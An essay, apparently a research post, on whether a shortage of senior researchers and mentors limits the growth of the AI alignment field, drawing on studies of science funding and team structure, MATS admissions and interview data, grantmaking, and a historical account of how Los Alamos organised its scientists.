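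Growing a field quickly also causes more total disruption than growing it slowly to the same size, if doubling the yearly growth more than doubles the yearly disruption. Economists often model disruption as rising with the square of the yearly change. Under that assumption, adding 100 scientists a year for five years causes 5 × 100², or 50,000, units of disruption, while adding 50 a year for ten years causes 10 × 50², or 25,000. The slower route leaves the field with fewer researchers in the meantime, so the faster route may still be worth it if the work has a deadline, as many people in alignment believe theirs does.

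### How much of the money goes into pay

Funding can also fail to produce much more research because it raises researchers' pay. Training a scientist takes years, so when a government spends more, employers at first compete for existing scientists. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared federal research spending with scientists' pay in a large US household survey. Pay rose significantly when spending did, particularly in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to the article *rerouting the pork barrel*, there was no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, which makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation.

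Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research spending may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they count higher pay as if it were more research. Private companies have to match the higher pay, which reduces the research they do and offsets some of the government's gain.

These pay figures do not separate senior scientists from junior ones, so they show a shortage of trained people in general, not of senior scientists in particular. They also cover only the short run. Freeman and Van Reenen expect higher pay to draw more people into science eventually, and much of the growth in postdocs during the NIH doubling came from abroad.

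### Bigger groups and taller teams

The argument about supervision concerns what happens inside a group as it grows, whereas the studies so far concern whole fields. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, examined nearly 400 principal investigators in the British life sciences. Larger groups published more papers, but a group twice the size published less than twice as many, and group size was only very weakly linked to citations or the standing of the journals. At that rate, a funder usually gets more papers by funding new small groups than by enlarging existing ones, as long as there are people fit to lead the new groups.

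That is what one would expect if members of larger groups get less of their leader's attention, but the study compares different groups at one time. Able leaders attract both money and recruits, so part of the advantage of large groups may come from their leaders, and adding people may help less than it appears to. On the other hand, a large laboratory may take on slow, ambitious projects that yield few papers, in which case counting papers would understate what its extra members contribute.

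Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used scientists' own statements of who did what on a paper to work out what share of each team led the research, then estimated that share for some 16 million other papers. In a flat team many members lead, while in a tall one a few lead and the rest support them. Tall teams' work was less novel and more often developed existing ideas. Tall teams also raised their leaders' output and lowered that of the other members. The pattern held when the same person worked in both kinds of team.

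If team structure affects novelty, a field where a few leads supervise many juniors will produce plenty of work on existing agendas but few new agendas. In MATS's terms, it would have plenty of work for Iterators but produce few Connectors. But teams also choose a structure to suit the task. A project that extends a known method can use many assistants, and one looking for a new idea often can't, so the task may explain both the team's structure and the novelty of its results.

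### Why this does not identify the binding constraint

Waldinger's findings about students are good evidence that the quality of senior researchers shapes the next generation, at least in mathematics. But quality can matter a great deal even in a field that has enough supervisors, since a department with plenty of professors would still train its students worse if it replaced its best professors with mediocre ones. The dismissals also show the harm from losing some of the world's leading mathematicians, which is probably much larger than the benefit of adding a few competent supervisors.

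The evidence on funding shows that a large, sudden increase can bring disappointing results, but a shortage of supervisors is only one possible cause. Higher pay, bigger grants and the disruption of rapid growth could have the same effect, and some of those problems fade once growth slows.

Falling returns are even less conclusive, because they can also occur when money is the limit. Suppose the tenth member of a laboratory adds one good paper every two years and an eleventh would add one every three. Returns are falling, but the laboratory would still produce more with the eleventh person. If it has a suitable applicant and lacks only the salary, money is the limit. To show that supervision was the limit, researchers would have to find similar groups, give some of them the salary for another junior researcher and others more of a lead researcher's time, and compare how much good research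 each produced.

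## What the alignment field's own interviews and admissions figures show

Nobody has run such an experiment in alignment. The evidence from inside the field is managers' accounts of hiring and the mentored fellowships' admissions records. The two seem to conflict, because managers say they lack experienced people to supervise juniors, while MATS turns away most of the people who offer to supervise.

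### What managers have said since 2023

In a memo of discussion points, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued that more teams should pursue different approaches in parallel, and that the main obstacle was a lack of good research leads. He thought engineers were much easier to train. Machine learning courses can run at scale because they rely on ordinary tutors, who are plentiful. A research lead has to work out which danger a project addresses and how it would help, and alignment has few settled results to check such ideas against.

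Kidd gave four examples. Redwood Research, a non-profit, had shrunk, partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a long hiring freeze but took on five people as soon as a particular researcher joined. Few people had founded alignment organisations, though many were interested in the field. Anthropic was hiring a lot, but its safety teams were still small.

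MIRI's hiring freeze is what one would expect if a shortage of leads were limiting growth, but it is a single case, and organisations freeze hiring for many reasons. The Anthropic example is out of date, since Kidd now says the company's alignment science team is growing fast.

In early 2024 MATS began a round of interviews, partly to check the common claim that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck. Its staff spoke to 31 people for 30 minutes to two hours each. The interviewees, all anonymous, were senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. The interviewers concluded that the claim was partly right. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there, skill at managing people often mattered more than original ideas. Smaller organisations usually got enough ideas from their founders but were short of money.

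Many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. At that ratio, each Amplifier manages five Iterators, and each Connector supplies ideas for 25 to 50. These organisations therefore needed research managers far more than new people to set direction. Some had hoped to find managers who also had a strong research vision, but such people seemed worse at compromise, so the organisations settled for people skills and some familiarity with the field. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, also said in April 2024 that a shortage of managers would probably limit its growth.

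By the end of 2025 the emphasis had moved to senior researchers. MATS Research interviewed 23 people then, mostly team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. They said that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls, even if there is money for more, and that an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its supervisors. Many therefore hire only people who need little supervision, usually people who are already senior.

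Leads with no time to train anyone can't risk a bad hire, so they rely heavily on trusted references. Ordinary academic letters help little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

If the interviewees are right, the shortage perpetuates itself. Organisations that hire only experienced people train few juniors, and in the growth model, having fewer juniors per lead reduces the number of leads later.

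An extra lead would not have helped the larger organisations that had room to grow but were held back by headcount rules. This could matter a good deal for the field if these organisations employ many of its senior researchers, but MATS Research gives no figure.

MATS gives no numbers for the main finding either, and calls its report a synthesis of impressions. A reader can't tell whether 20 of the 23 named supervision as their biggest problem or only eight did. MATS also chose the organisations, and it interviewed the people who reject applicants. They see how much help an applicant would need, but not how the applicant would have turned out. As one reader of the 2024 results pointed out, asking existing organisations about their need for Connectors is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, so the interviews are especially poor at measuring that need.

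MATS raises donations for a programme that supplies mentorship, and its 2025 report ends by inviting them. That doesn't make the report's findings wrong, but the field should want independent confirmation, and there is little. Zurek's review reaches the same view of senior researchers, but Zurek concedes that outside the part on grantmaking it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, so several publications that agree may amount to one source.

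### The mentors whom MATS turned away

MATS received applications from 87 would-be mentors for its winter 2024–25 programme. Together they asked for 223 scholars (now called fellows), but MATS planned to admit 80. To help choose between the mentors, MATS invited about 30 experienced people to advise it, and 12 were available.

The advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted everyone with an average of at least 7, and added some with averages between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. The applicants and accepted mentors fell into five tracks, and the published figures for applicants add up to 86.

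| Track | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| All | 86 | 38 | 44% |

MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022. For winter 2026 it accepted 27 per cent, according to Kidd's comments under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). In the post, Kidd says mentor applications were growing by 50 per cent a year, while the number of researchers who went on to work in the field was growing by 25 per cent. If a shortage of willing mentors were holding the field back, mentor applications should be growing more slowly than the number of researchers.

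Good mentors may still be too few if most applicants would mentor badly. MATS says it set the cut-offs for mentors at 5 and 7 partly to get good mentors and partly to end up with 80 scholars. A programme with room for twice as many scholars would presumably have set them lower, so what kept out mentors near the cut-offs was a shortage of places for scholars. MATS also had a waiting list of mentors, which it used when some accepted mentors took fewer scholars than it offered them.

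MATS filled only 77 of the 80 places, even with the waiting list. Mentors evidently request more scholars than they take, so the surplus of supervision was much smaller than the gap between 223 requests and 80 places.

A low rating didn't always mean that someone would be a poor supervisor, either, because MATS asked its advisors about the value of each applicant's research as well as about the applicant. Interpretability attracted the most applicants and had the lowest acceptance rate, probably because the advisors thought the programme needed only a limited amount of it. Such judgements are controversial. One critic commented on Kidd's post that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in alignment. Kidd replied that the dispute was about two people and that the decision had been hard.

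So in that cohort MATS ran out of places before it ran out of acceptable mentors, though perhaps not long before. Because it keeps individual ratings confidential, it is hard to say how much of the later fall to 27 per cent has the same cause. The summer 2026 programme, its largest so far, suggests that the number of places still mattered. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which was more than twice as many mentors as 18 months earlier but only about 50 per cent more fellows. The two counts may treat mentors who share fellows differently, and MATS may have lowered its standards to reach 100 mentors. But if each of those mentors had wanted about 2.6 fellows, the average for mentor applicants in 2024, they could have taken around 250 in total.

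MATS could test whether its standard for mentors is too high. It has already accepted some mentors rated between 5 and 7, and it could compare their fellows' results with those of fellows under higher-rated mentors in the same track. If there were no difference, the field would have more capable supervisors than its senior researchers believe.

The managers who complain of a shortage may still be right, because they need a different kind of supervision from what MATS mentors provide. A MATS mentor typically supervises two or three people for about three months, and MATS finds the fellows, pays them and gives them a research manager. A lead who hires someone takes on years of supervision, usually without that help. Many researchers might gladly mentor two people for a summer but have no room for another permanent team member. The field's growth depends more on long-term supervision, since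 few juniors become leads in three months.

### How to read the acceptance rates

Fellowships have also become much harder to get into. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025 (about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage of the application). One fellowship at Anthropic took 32 people from more than 2,000 applicants. Zurek finds that many fellowships accept less than 3 per cent of applicants.

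The most detailed figures are for MATS in summer 2026 and come from the section *How many applicants made it to each stage?* of an unsigned analysis of MATS's records.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Applied to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
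| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Mentors' teams ranked 189 people. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. With more places, it could probably have admitted most of those 63 immediately, but the figures don't show that mentors wanted 2,000 people they couldn't take. Nor do they show that the unranked applicants were unsuitable, since a team with one place to fill has little reason to rank its twentieth choice.

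Some people are also counted several times in the low acceptance rates because they apply more than once. About 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, another part of the same analysis. Someone who applies twice to each of three fellowships and is accepted on the last attempt receives five rejections, but the field has not lost that person. Adding up rejections across fellowships would therefore greatly overstate how much talent the fellowships waste.

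Programmes waste some of their places because selection is unreliable. MATS (2026), the summary of the analysis, reports that the content of applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test that strongly influenced admission had almost no relation to those ratings. These relationships are weak partly because mentors rate only the people who were admitted, all of whom had fairly strong applications. Still, some applicants who narrowly missed a place would surely have done better than some who got one.

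The same data provide weak evidence on the value of trusted references. Applicants with a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation were more likely to get in, but having one did little to improve predictions of their later ratings once the rest of the application was taken into account. The samples were small, and the analysis recorded where referees worked, not what they wrote. Managers may well learn more from a phone call with someone they know.

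Zurek also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which is hard to explain by a shortage of mentors or places alone. If programmes with thousands of applicants leave places empty, their selectors either find too few applicants who are good enough or lack the time to identify them. A lack of time to identify them would still be a shortage of experienced people's time, but in admissions rather than supervision.

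### The dispute over falling quality

If applicants were getting worse as the field grows, managers would report that newcomers need too much supervision even if the number of supervisors kept pace. Under the founders post, Kidd argued about whether this was happening with a critic who had long judged grant applications. Kidd wrote that the standard at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. The critic thought that the typical participant had become worse with each recent cohort, and that by the end of a programme half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed.

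The unsigned analysis includes mentors' ratings of their fellows, in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, and the number of completed applications, in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Average rating (out of 10) | Fellows rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 7.34 | 33% |
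| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 7.52 | 40% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | none yet | none yet |

The ratings show neither a steady rise nor a decline. Ratings from different cohorts aren't strictly comparable, because the mentors change and may expect more as the field matures. The analysis also needs careful reading, because its author writes that the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, while the accompanying table shows it falling from 44 to 35 per cent.

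The critic's main complaint was about fellows' understanding of AI risk and strategy, which these averages barely reflect. Mentors score fellows on four things, including knowledge of AI safety, but the four scores rise and fall together, as if each mentor were scoring one overall impression. Kidd agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about how well someone carries out research. A cohort could therefore become better at running experiments but worse at judging which ones matter, and still get the same ratings.

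That would reduce the supply of leads, because a lead's job is to choose the questions. In the growth model, it would lower p, the share of juniors who become senior each year, even while the number of juniors and their ratings looked healthy.

The two also disagreed about whether the field can attract more people and then filter out the weaker ones. Kidd thought this would not be very difficult because fellowships and funders can keep their standards high however many people apply. The critic replied that people who feel unfairly excluded learn to imitate what selectors look for, or press selectors to lower their standards, which makes every application harder to judge. If the critic is right, a large increase in applicants takes up senior researchers' time even when nearly all the applicants are rejected.

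### Too few organisations, founders or generalists

Some people who accept that mentors are scarce think the answer is to found more organisations, because people learn to lead by leading. Many capable mentors work at large AI companies, where they have good colleagues, plenty of computing power and little reason to take on newcomers. A researcher who has managed people in another industry could lead a team of three to ten, starting by repeating other people's experiments or extending existing agendas. If the organisation failed, little would be lost, because its staff could apply what they had learned elsewhere and many of them would otherwise have done no safety work.

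A founder who made this argument while hiring for a new organisation guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one covered those who could do so within six months with decent mentorship. The higher figure therefore depends on the mentorship that managers say is missing. Even the lower figure would be a serious loss, and it suggests that many applicants need less supervision than employers fear.

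New organisations would test who can lead, which existing ones rarely do when they hire only people with a track record. But experienced researchers worry about the quality of the work that founders without a track record would produce. Founders have to make hard judgements about what to work on, usually without a mentor or clear feedback when those judgements are wrong. On this view, a founder needs to be a research lead already or have one as a partner, so the shortage of organisations is largely due to the shortage of leads.

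By late 2025 Kidd had changed his emphasis. His memo had named research leads as the primary constraint, but his post on founders names training programmes and founders. He argues that the field gives researchers more status and pay than founders, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He warns that the post contains strong opinions with less support than he would like, and that as a founder he has an interest in the matter. His critic answered that anyone who just wants the field to grow could join a large existing organisation, since these can absorb a great deal of talent.

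The evidence for a shortage of founders is still weak. Zurek knows of no incubator (a programme for new founders) that has reported too few promising candidates. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS mentors judged that 16 per cent of the scholars they evaluated could found a safety organisation within a year. Those scholars might not have run one well, but the figure doesn't suggest that potential founders are extremely rare.

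The evidence is better for a shortage of generalists, the people who run programmes, recruit staff and keep organisations working. Staff at two organisations that train generalists spoke to about 30 senior people in the field over six months. They reported that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts attract hundreds of applicants, of whom perhaps zero to five meet the basic requirements. They counted about 7 fellowships for generalist roles, with some 300 places a year, and more than 20 fellowships for researchers.

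These trainers have the same kind of interest in their diagnosis as MATS has in its own, and they were recruiting for a new programme when they published it. But their account of research posts is informative because it does little to serve that interest. If an employer has dozens of qualified applicants for a research post and hires one, the limit must be money or supervision rather than applicants. More generalists would help with supervision only to the extent that they take work from leads. An Amplifier who runs weekly meetings and notices when a project is stuck does that, but an accountant may save a lead very little time unless the lead has been doing the accounts.

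### Money, and the people who give it out

Some parts of the field are short of money, though many employers say they have enough. The small organisations in MATS's 2024 interviews generally wanted more funding. MATS scholars who finished in early 2024 named funding and their publication record as the biggest remaining obstacles to a career in the field. Zurek estimates that well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It won't fund some kinds of project, and those projects may struggle however much money it has.

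The foundation's capacity to judge proposals is limited too. In 2025 its technical AI safety team had three people investigating grants worth more than $140 million, or about $46 million each. A grantmaker with that much to hand out may sensibly make one large grant to an established organisation rather than twenty small ones to unknown researchers, because twenty grants take far more time to investigate.

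Grantmaking teams can grow quickly from a low base. Coefficient's technical team has tripled in about a year, according to Zurek, and Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10. There are only 30 to 60 grantmakers in the world, so another 30 would make a large difference, and some of the current ones came straight from university. The shortage of grantmakers therefore looks easier to fix than the shortage of research leads. However, Zurek suspects that teams can't grow much faster than this without losing quality, which is consistent with Penrose's argument.

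Much more money may come from Anthropic's founders and employees. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever donated. Anthropic had also just opened a sale in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares.

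People have promised or could raise these sums, but far less had demonstrably arrived by then. Transformer lists $20 million from the company to a group that backs political candidates who favour AI safety rules, and about $400,000 from its employees to political campaigns. None of that pays for alignment research. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and donors may prefer global health, politics or other causes. Some possible recipients would also refuse the money, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives.

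One per cent of the $37.8 billion pledged is $378 million. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing and office space, that would pay for 1,260 researchers for a year, about twice the technical workforce in the 2025 count. With five juniors to each lead, about 210 of them would have to be leads. If those leads don't exist, the money will go to higher salaries or computing power, or stay unspent, and a shortage of supervisors will limit growth even at organisations where it doesn't now.

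### Paying for answers instead of supervising

One way round the limit would be to pay for finished research and let people supervise themselves. A researcher about to join MATS proposed a public website where senior researchers post open questions and organisations offer a bounty for each answer. Anyone could try, without a place on a fellowship. The size of the bounty would show newcomers which questions experienced people consider worth months of work, and a good answer would give employers strong evidence of ability. Software companies already pay strangers to fix bugs and find security flaws, and sometimes hire the best of them.

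A bounty pays only at the end, and most people have to pay rent in the meantime. One reader who wanted to work on alignment said he could take a modest grant with the chance of a bonus, but couldn't work unpaid for nine months and risk someone else answering first. Supporting people like him would require grantmakers to judge in advance who deserves funding.

A MATS mentor expected an hour of his time to produce more research if he spent it mentoring than setting and judging bounties. He said it takes a lot of time to find a question that is both important and precise enough to offer a prize for, and a lot more to check whether a submission really answers it.

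Whether he is right depends on how many bad submissions arrive for each good one. If a mentor spends two hours a week for 12 weeks on each fellow, and half of the projects give a sound result, each sound result takes 48 hours of mentoring. Suppose a bounty question takes eight hours to write and each submission takes five hours to check. The bounty then takes 28 hours to get one sound result if one submission in four is sound, and 58 hours if one in ten is. The two methods take equal time at one in eight, and a prize open to anyone could easily draw a lower share of sound submissions. Mentoring also trains someone who may become a lead, which a bounty does only incidentally.

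Under the proposal, a prediction market would do the checking. An organisation would bet that no paper answering its question would reach a certain number of citations by a certain date, and researchers with an answer would bet against it shortly before publishing. The organisation's losses would be their prize. No mentor would have to read anything, but the winners might wait a year or more for their money, and citations favour well-known researchers.

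Bounties seem most useful when answers are easy to check, such as a proof that a computer can verify or a method that has to beat a stated score. When an expert has to decide whether an experiment measured the right thing, the expert still has to do most of the work.

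## How the Manhattan Project spread a few scientists' judgement over a large workforce

The Manhattan Project also depended on experts who could judge whether other people's work was sound, and they had far more work to judge. The project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. About two-thirds were building plants and housing, and most of the others were operating the plants, which made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. A small minority did research at several laboratories, including the one at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs.

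### How large Los Alamos was

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, and two colleagues planned the laboratory for about 100 scientists and a somewhat larger total staff, according to its official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). David Hawkins, who wrote the volume on the war years, had been an administrator there, so he knew the laboratory well but was writing about his own colleagues and director.

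The laboratory soon outgrew the plan. Its working population doubled about every nine months, or grew by roughly 150 per cent a year. At that rate it would have grown eightfold between April 1943 and July 1945. The monthly payroll shows roughly how the staff changed.

| Month | Salaried staff | Hourly workers |
|---|---|---|
| June 1943 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| June 1944 | $160,000 | negligible |
| June 1945 | $175,000 | $130,000 |

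The hourly workers were labourers and builders in 1943, but by 1945 they included machinists and other shop workers, who had moved from monthly to hourly pay that January. The payroll understates the growth because it leaves out the many soldiers who worked in the laboratory. By the end of June 1945 the two main machine shops employed 446 men, more than the whole chemistry and metallurgy division. The number of scientists kept rising until almost the end of the war, but they made up a shrinking share of new recruits.

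Los Alamos had more trouble finding junior scientists and skilled technicians than senior scientists. It needed only a few senior scientists, its members usually knew them already, and many wanted to come. Juniors were needed in much larger numbers, but security rules prevented the laboratory from recruiting at universities, and the army was drafting young scientists. Los Alamos got some of them back as soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment, and in May 1945, 29 per cent of the unit's members there had college degrees.

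### Where the senior scientists came from

Hawkins and colleagues name 29 people, besides Oppenheimer, among the first scientific staff. Nine of them had already been working under Oppenheimer on the physics of the bomb, at the universities of California, Minnesota and Wisconsin and at Stanford and Purdue. Others came from elsewhere in the bomb project or from unrelated war work. Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher had been at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's radar laboratory, and Edward Teller at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which was working on plutonium. Many were on leave from university posts.

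Several scientists brought whole groups and their equipment to Los Alamos. Robert Wilson's group from Princeton went to Harvard to learn how to run a cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, then took it apart and shipped it to Los Alamos. A group from Wisconsin brought two other accelerators. Each group came with a leader, and could start work quickly because its members already knew one another and their instruments.

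The British mission began to arrive in December 1943. Britain had its own bomb project, but so many of its physicists were busy with other war work that it could pursue only parts of the problem. The mission's resident scientists were seven experimental nuclear physicists, five theorists, five specialists in explosives and two in electronics. The laboratory assigned them to existing groups in nearly all its divisions, though they could have formed a separate team under their leader, James Chadwick.

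Some of the most useful outsiders stayed only briefly. Most of the physicists at Los Alamos knew little about hydrodynamics, the study of how fluids move, which they needed because metal under enough pressure behaves like a fluid. Their early work on it was too formal and mathematical. Apart from the mathematician John von Neumann's contributions, most of the simple physical understanding came from conversations with the British consultant Geoffrey Taylor. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr noticed that small production problems had drawn people away from studying fission itself, the splitting of atomic nuclei. This had made some important predictions unreliable. His interest led to new experiments and calculations that settled many of the open questions.

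Other senior staff arrived as the work changed. Enrico Fermi came from Chicago in September 1944. Samuel Allison, who had directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, and Hartley Rowe, the chief engineer of the United Fruit Company, came in November. Rowe took charge of turning rough models into something factories could make. At about the same time, a group at the California Institute of Technology was finishing its research on rockets. Oppenheimer arranged for it to work on detonators, fuses and test bombs, using its own procurement staff and test sites.

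Universities and industry had already trained these people over decades, and the war made it possible to move them to the project within months. In the growth model's terms, nearly all the leads came by lateral entry, so the laboratory could grow without waiting for its juniors to become leads. This helps explain how it grew at about five times the 30 per cent a year that Brooks cites as the safe limit for a large project.

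### How the newcomers learned the problem

In April 1943, Oppenheimer's colleague Robert Serber gave the new staff a set of lectures on what physicists then knew about the bomb. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. This reaction grows only if the piece of uranium is above a certain size, called the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape through the surface of a smaller piece. A bomb therefore has to keep its material below that threshold until the right moment and then bring it above very fast. If a stray neutron starts the reaction too early, the material blows itself apart before much of it has reacted.

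A newcomer could see from this outline why each task mattered. For example, anyone calculating the critical mass needed to know how many neutrons each fission released and how often a passing neutron would split a nucleus, be absorbed or bounce off. A group could measure one of these quantities without having to design a bomb, while theorists worked out how to combine the results.

Conferences later that month turned the outline into a programme for physics, chemistry, metallurgy and ordnance (the weapon's mechanism and casing). The experimental physicists planned "differential" experiments, which would measure one nuclear property at a time, and "integral" experiments, in which they would build an arrangement that resembled the bomb in some respects to see whether the theory had left something out.

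The most important integral experiment of the first year was a small reactor nicknamed the Water Boiler, which first ran in May 1944. The theorists had predicted its critical mass almost perfectly. They pointed out that this was partly luck, because they had made some blind assumptions, but the accuracy of the prediction was still good evidence that they had combined the separate measurements correctly.

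The physicists planned to measure first how many neutrons plutonium released when it split. Nobody had yet measured this, and the government had already committed a great deal of money to producing plutonium, which would be useless for a bomb if the number was too low. By the summer of 1943 they had found that it was high enough.

A committee of five outside experts reviewed the programme during the conferences. It approved the physics but wanted engineering to start at once, as Oppenheimer had already urged, and wanted Los Alamos to do the final purification of plutonium. It estimated that the engineering alone would double the staff. The simplest bomb design used a gun to fire one piece of nuclear material into another, but an ordinary gun powerful enough for plutonium would have been too big for an aircraft. E. L. Rose, a gun expert on the committee, pointed out that this gun did not have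 to last, so the designers could make it much lighter. A less experienced engineer might have spent months trying to shrink a durable gun.

### From Oppenheimer to the groups

Oppenheimer answered to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the whole Manhattan Project. Four divisions worked under Oppenheimer: experimental physics under Bacher, theoretical physics under Bethe, chemistry and metallurgy under Joseph Kennedy, and ordnance under the naval officer William Parsons. Each division was made up of groups, whose leaders reported to the division head. In March 1944 the theoretical division had five groups, so Bethe could direct it through five people.

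- Teller's group studied the hydrodynamics of implosion, in which explosives squeeze nuclear material from all sides, and the "Super", a proposed hydrogen bomb.
- Serber's group worked on how neutrons spread through material and ran the calculations on IBM machines.
- Victor Weisskopf's group calculated how much of the material would react before the bomb blew apart.
- Richard Feynman's group worked on further problems of how neutrons spread. Feynman was only 25.
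- Donald Flanders's group did computations.

A Governing Board coordinated the divisions. Its first members were Oppenheimer, the four division leaders and the heads of personnel and procurement. The board used the latest measurements to set basic requirements for the chemists and engineers. When the engineers had results, it told the metallurgists what to make. No division leader could settle such questions alone, because what was convenient for one division could be impossible for another.

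For the first eight months, the board also spent about two-thirds of its time on matters that needed no physicist, such as housing, transport and pay. It had to decide who should get a pickup truck, and it once allocated the last six apartments itself.

Scientists did much of the administration partly because few professional administrators understood research. Hawkins and colleagues think this made the laboratory more united but less efficient. The outside committee had recommended appointing an administrator to relieve Oppenheimer, but at first the laboratory found nobody suitable. David Dow, a New York lawyer, took over non-technical administration in January 1944.

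Group and division leaders also met in a Coordinating Council, mainly to exchange information. The most open meeting was a weekly colloquium for all "staff members", meaning people with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Anyone who attended regularly would get an accurate picture of the whole laboratory's problems and progress.

Scientists could talk freely inside the laboratory, which was unusual for a secret military project. The army normally told each person only what they needed for their own task. Many of the scientists had seen this obstruct other war research and strongly opposed it. They also argued that nobody could predict which specialists would need to work together. As a compromise, the scientists accepted severe limits on outside contact in return for open discussion inside the laboratory. For a year and a half they could not leave the local area or meet outside acquaintances,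 except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency.

Junior scientists who knew how their work fitted into the bomb were more likely to notice when an instruction made no sense, which should have reduced the control loss that Williamson described. But the official history gives no example of a colloquium that solved a technical problem, and describes the meetings as valuable mainly for maintaining a sense of common effort and responsibility.

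### The reorganisation of August 1944

At first the laboratory expected to use a gun design for both the uranium and plutonium bombs. Plutonium was harder because it gives off alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of light-element impurities. Those neutrons could start the reaction before the gun had brought the pieces together. The chemists therefore had to reduce some impurities to less than one part per million, and by the summer of 1944 they had nearly reached their goals.

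Meanwhile, physicists working on a uranium hydride bomb, a design the laboratory later abandoned, were measuring how uranium reacted to slow neutrons. Their results implied that a plutonium nucleus in a reactor would sometimes absorb a neutron without splitting and become a heavier form, plutonium-240. The longer the plutonium stayed in the reactor, the more plutonium-240 it would contain.

Until the summer of 1944, the physicists had tested only plutonium made in cyclotrons, which had received far less neutron radiation than plutonium made in a reactor. That summer they tested the first plutonium from the reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It contained plutonium-240, which often splits on its own and releases neutrons. Plutonium from the full-scale reactors at Hanford would contain even more plutonium-240. No gun the laboratory could build would be fast enough, and chemical purification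 could not help, because both isotopes are the same element. A plant to separate them would have required another huge investment and come too late.

Implosion was the only hope for the plutonium, as it could bring the material together much faster than a gun. In April 1943 the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been almost alone in thinking it the better method, but the laboratory had let him investigate it in case the gun failed. The Governing Board decided to strengthen the programme in October 1943, after new calculations showed that a powerful implosion would also compress the metal. By the following summer the laboratory had test facilities and trained people, but the results were discouraging. The design needed the material to be squeezed evenly, and experiments had shown jets of it running ahead of the main mass.

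Oppenheimer then rebuilt the laboratory around implosion. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on atomicarchive.com, dates his decision to July 1944, while Hawkins and colleagues date the reorganisation to August. By September the scientific divisions were as follows.

| Division | Leader | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| G (weapon physics) | Robert Bacher | Studying implosion by experiment and designing the core |
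| X (explosives) | George Kistiakowsky | Developing the explosive parts |
| O (ordnance) | William Parsons | The uranium gun, the final design and delivery |
| R (research) | Robert Wilson | Nuclear measurements |
| T (theoretical) | Hans Bethe | Calculations |
| CM (chemistry and metallurgy) | Joseph Kennedy | Purifying and shaping the materials |
| F | Enrico Fermi | The Water Boiler, the Super and alternative designs |

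The two new divisions, G and X, worked on separate parts of the same problem. Much of their staff transferred as existing groups. Bacher kept several groups that had worked under him in experimental physics, and both he and Kistiakowsky took others from ordnance. The junior staff in these groups changed division but kept their immediate supervisors. The chemists and physicists who had worked on the plutonium gun also moved easily to the new programme.

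On implosion, the theoretical, research and chemistry divisions now served the G and X divisions. Bethe's theoretical division assigned its theorists to particular experimental groups. They attended those groups' meetings, followed their work and gave advice when asked, so a group could get quicker answers from a theorist who already knew its experiment.

The theorists could not settle the design by calculation alone, though. G Division studied implosions using X-rays, magnetic measurements, an accelerator called a betatron, radioactive lanthanum and electrical contacts. *Critical assembly*, a technical history published in 1993, describes this mixture of methods as typical of Los Alamos, where scientists from several disciplines worked in teams, borrowed techniques from engineering and used trial and error because of the deadline.

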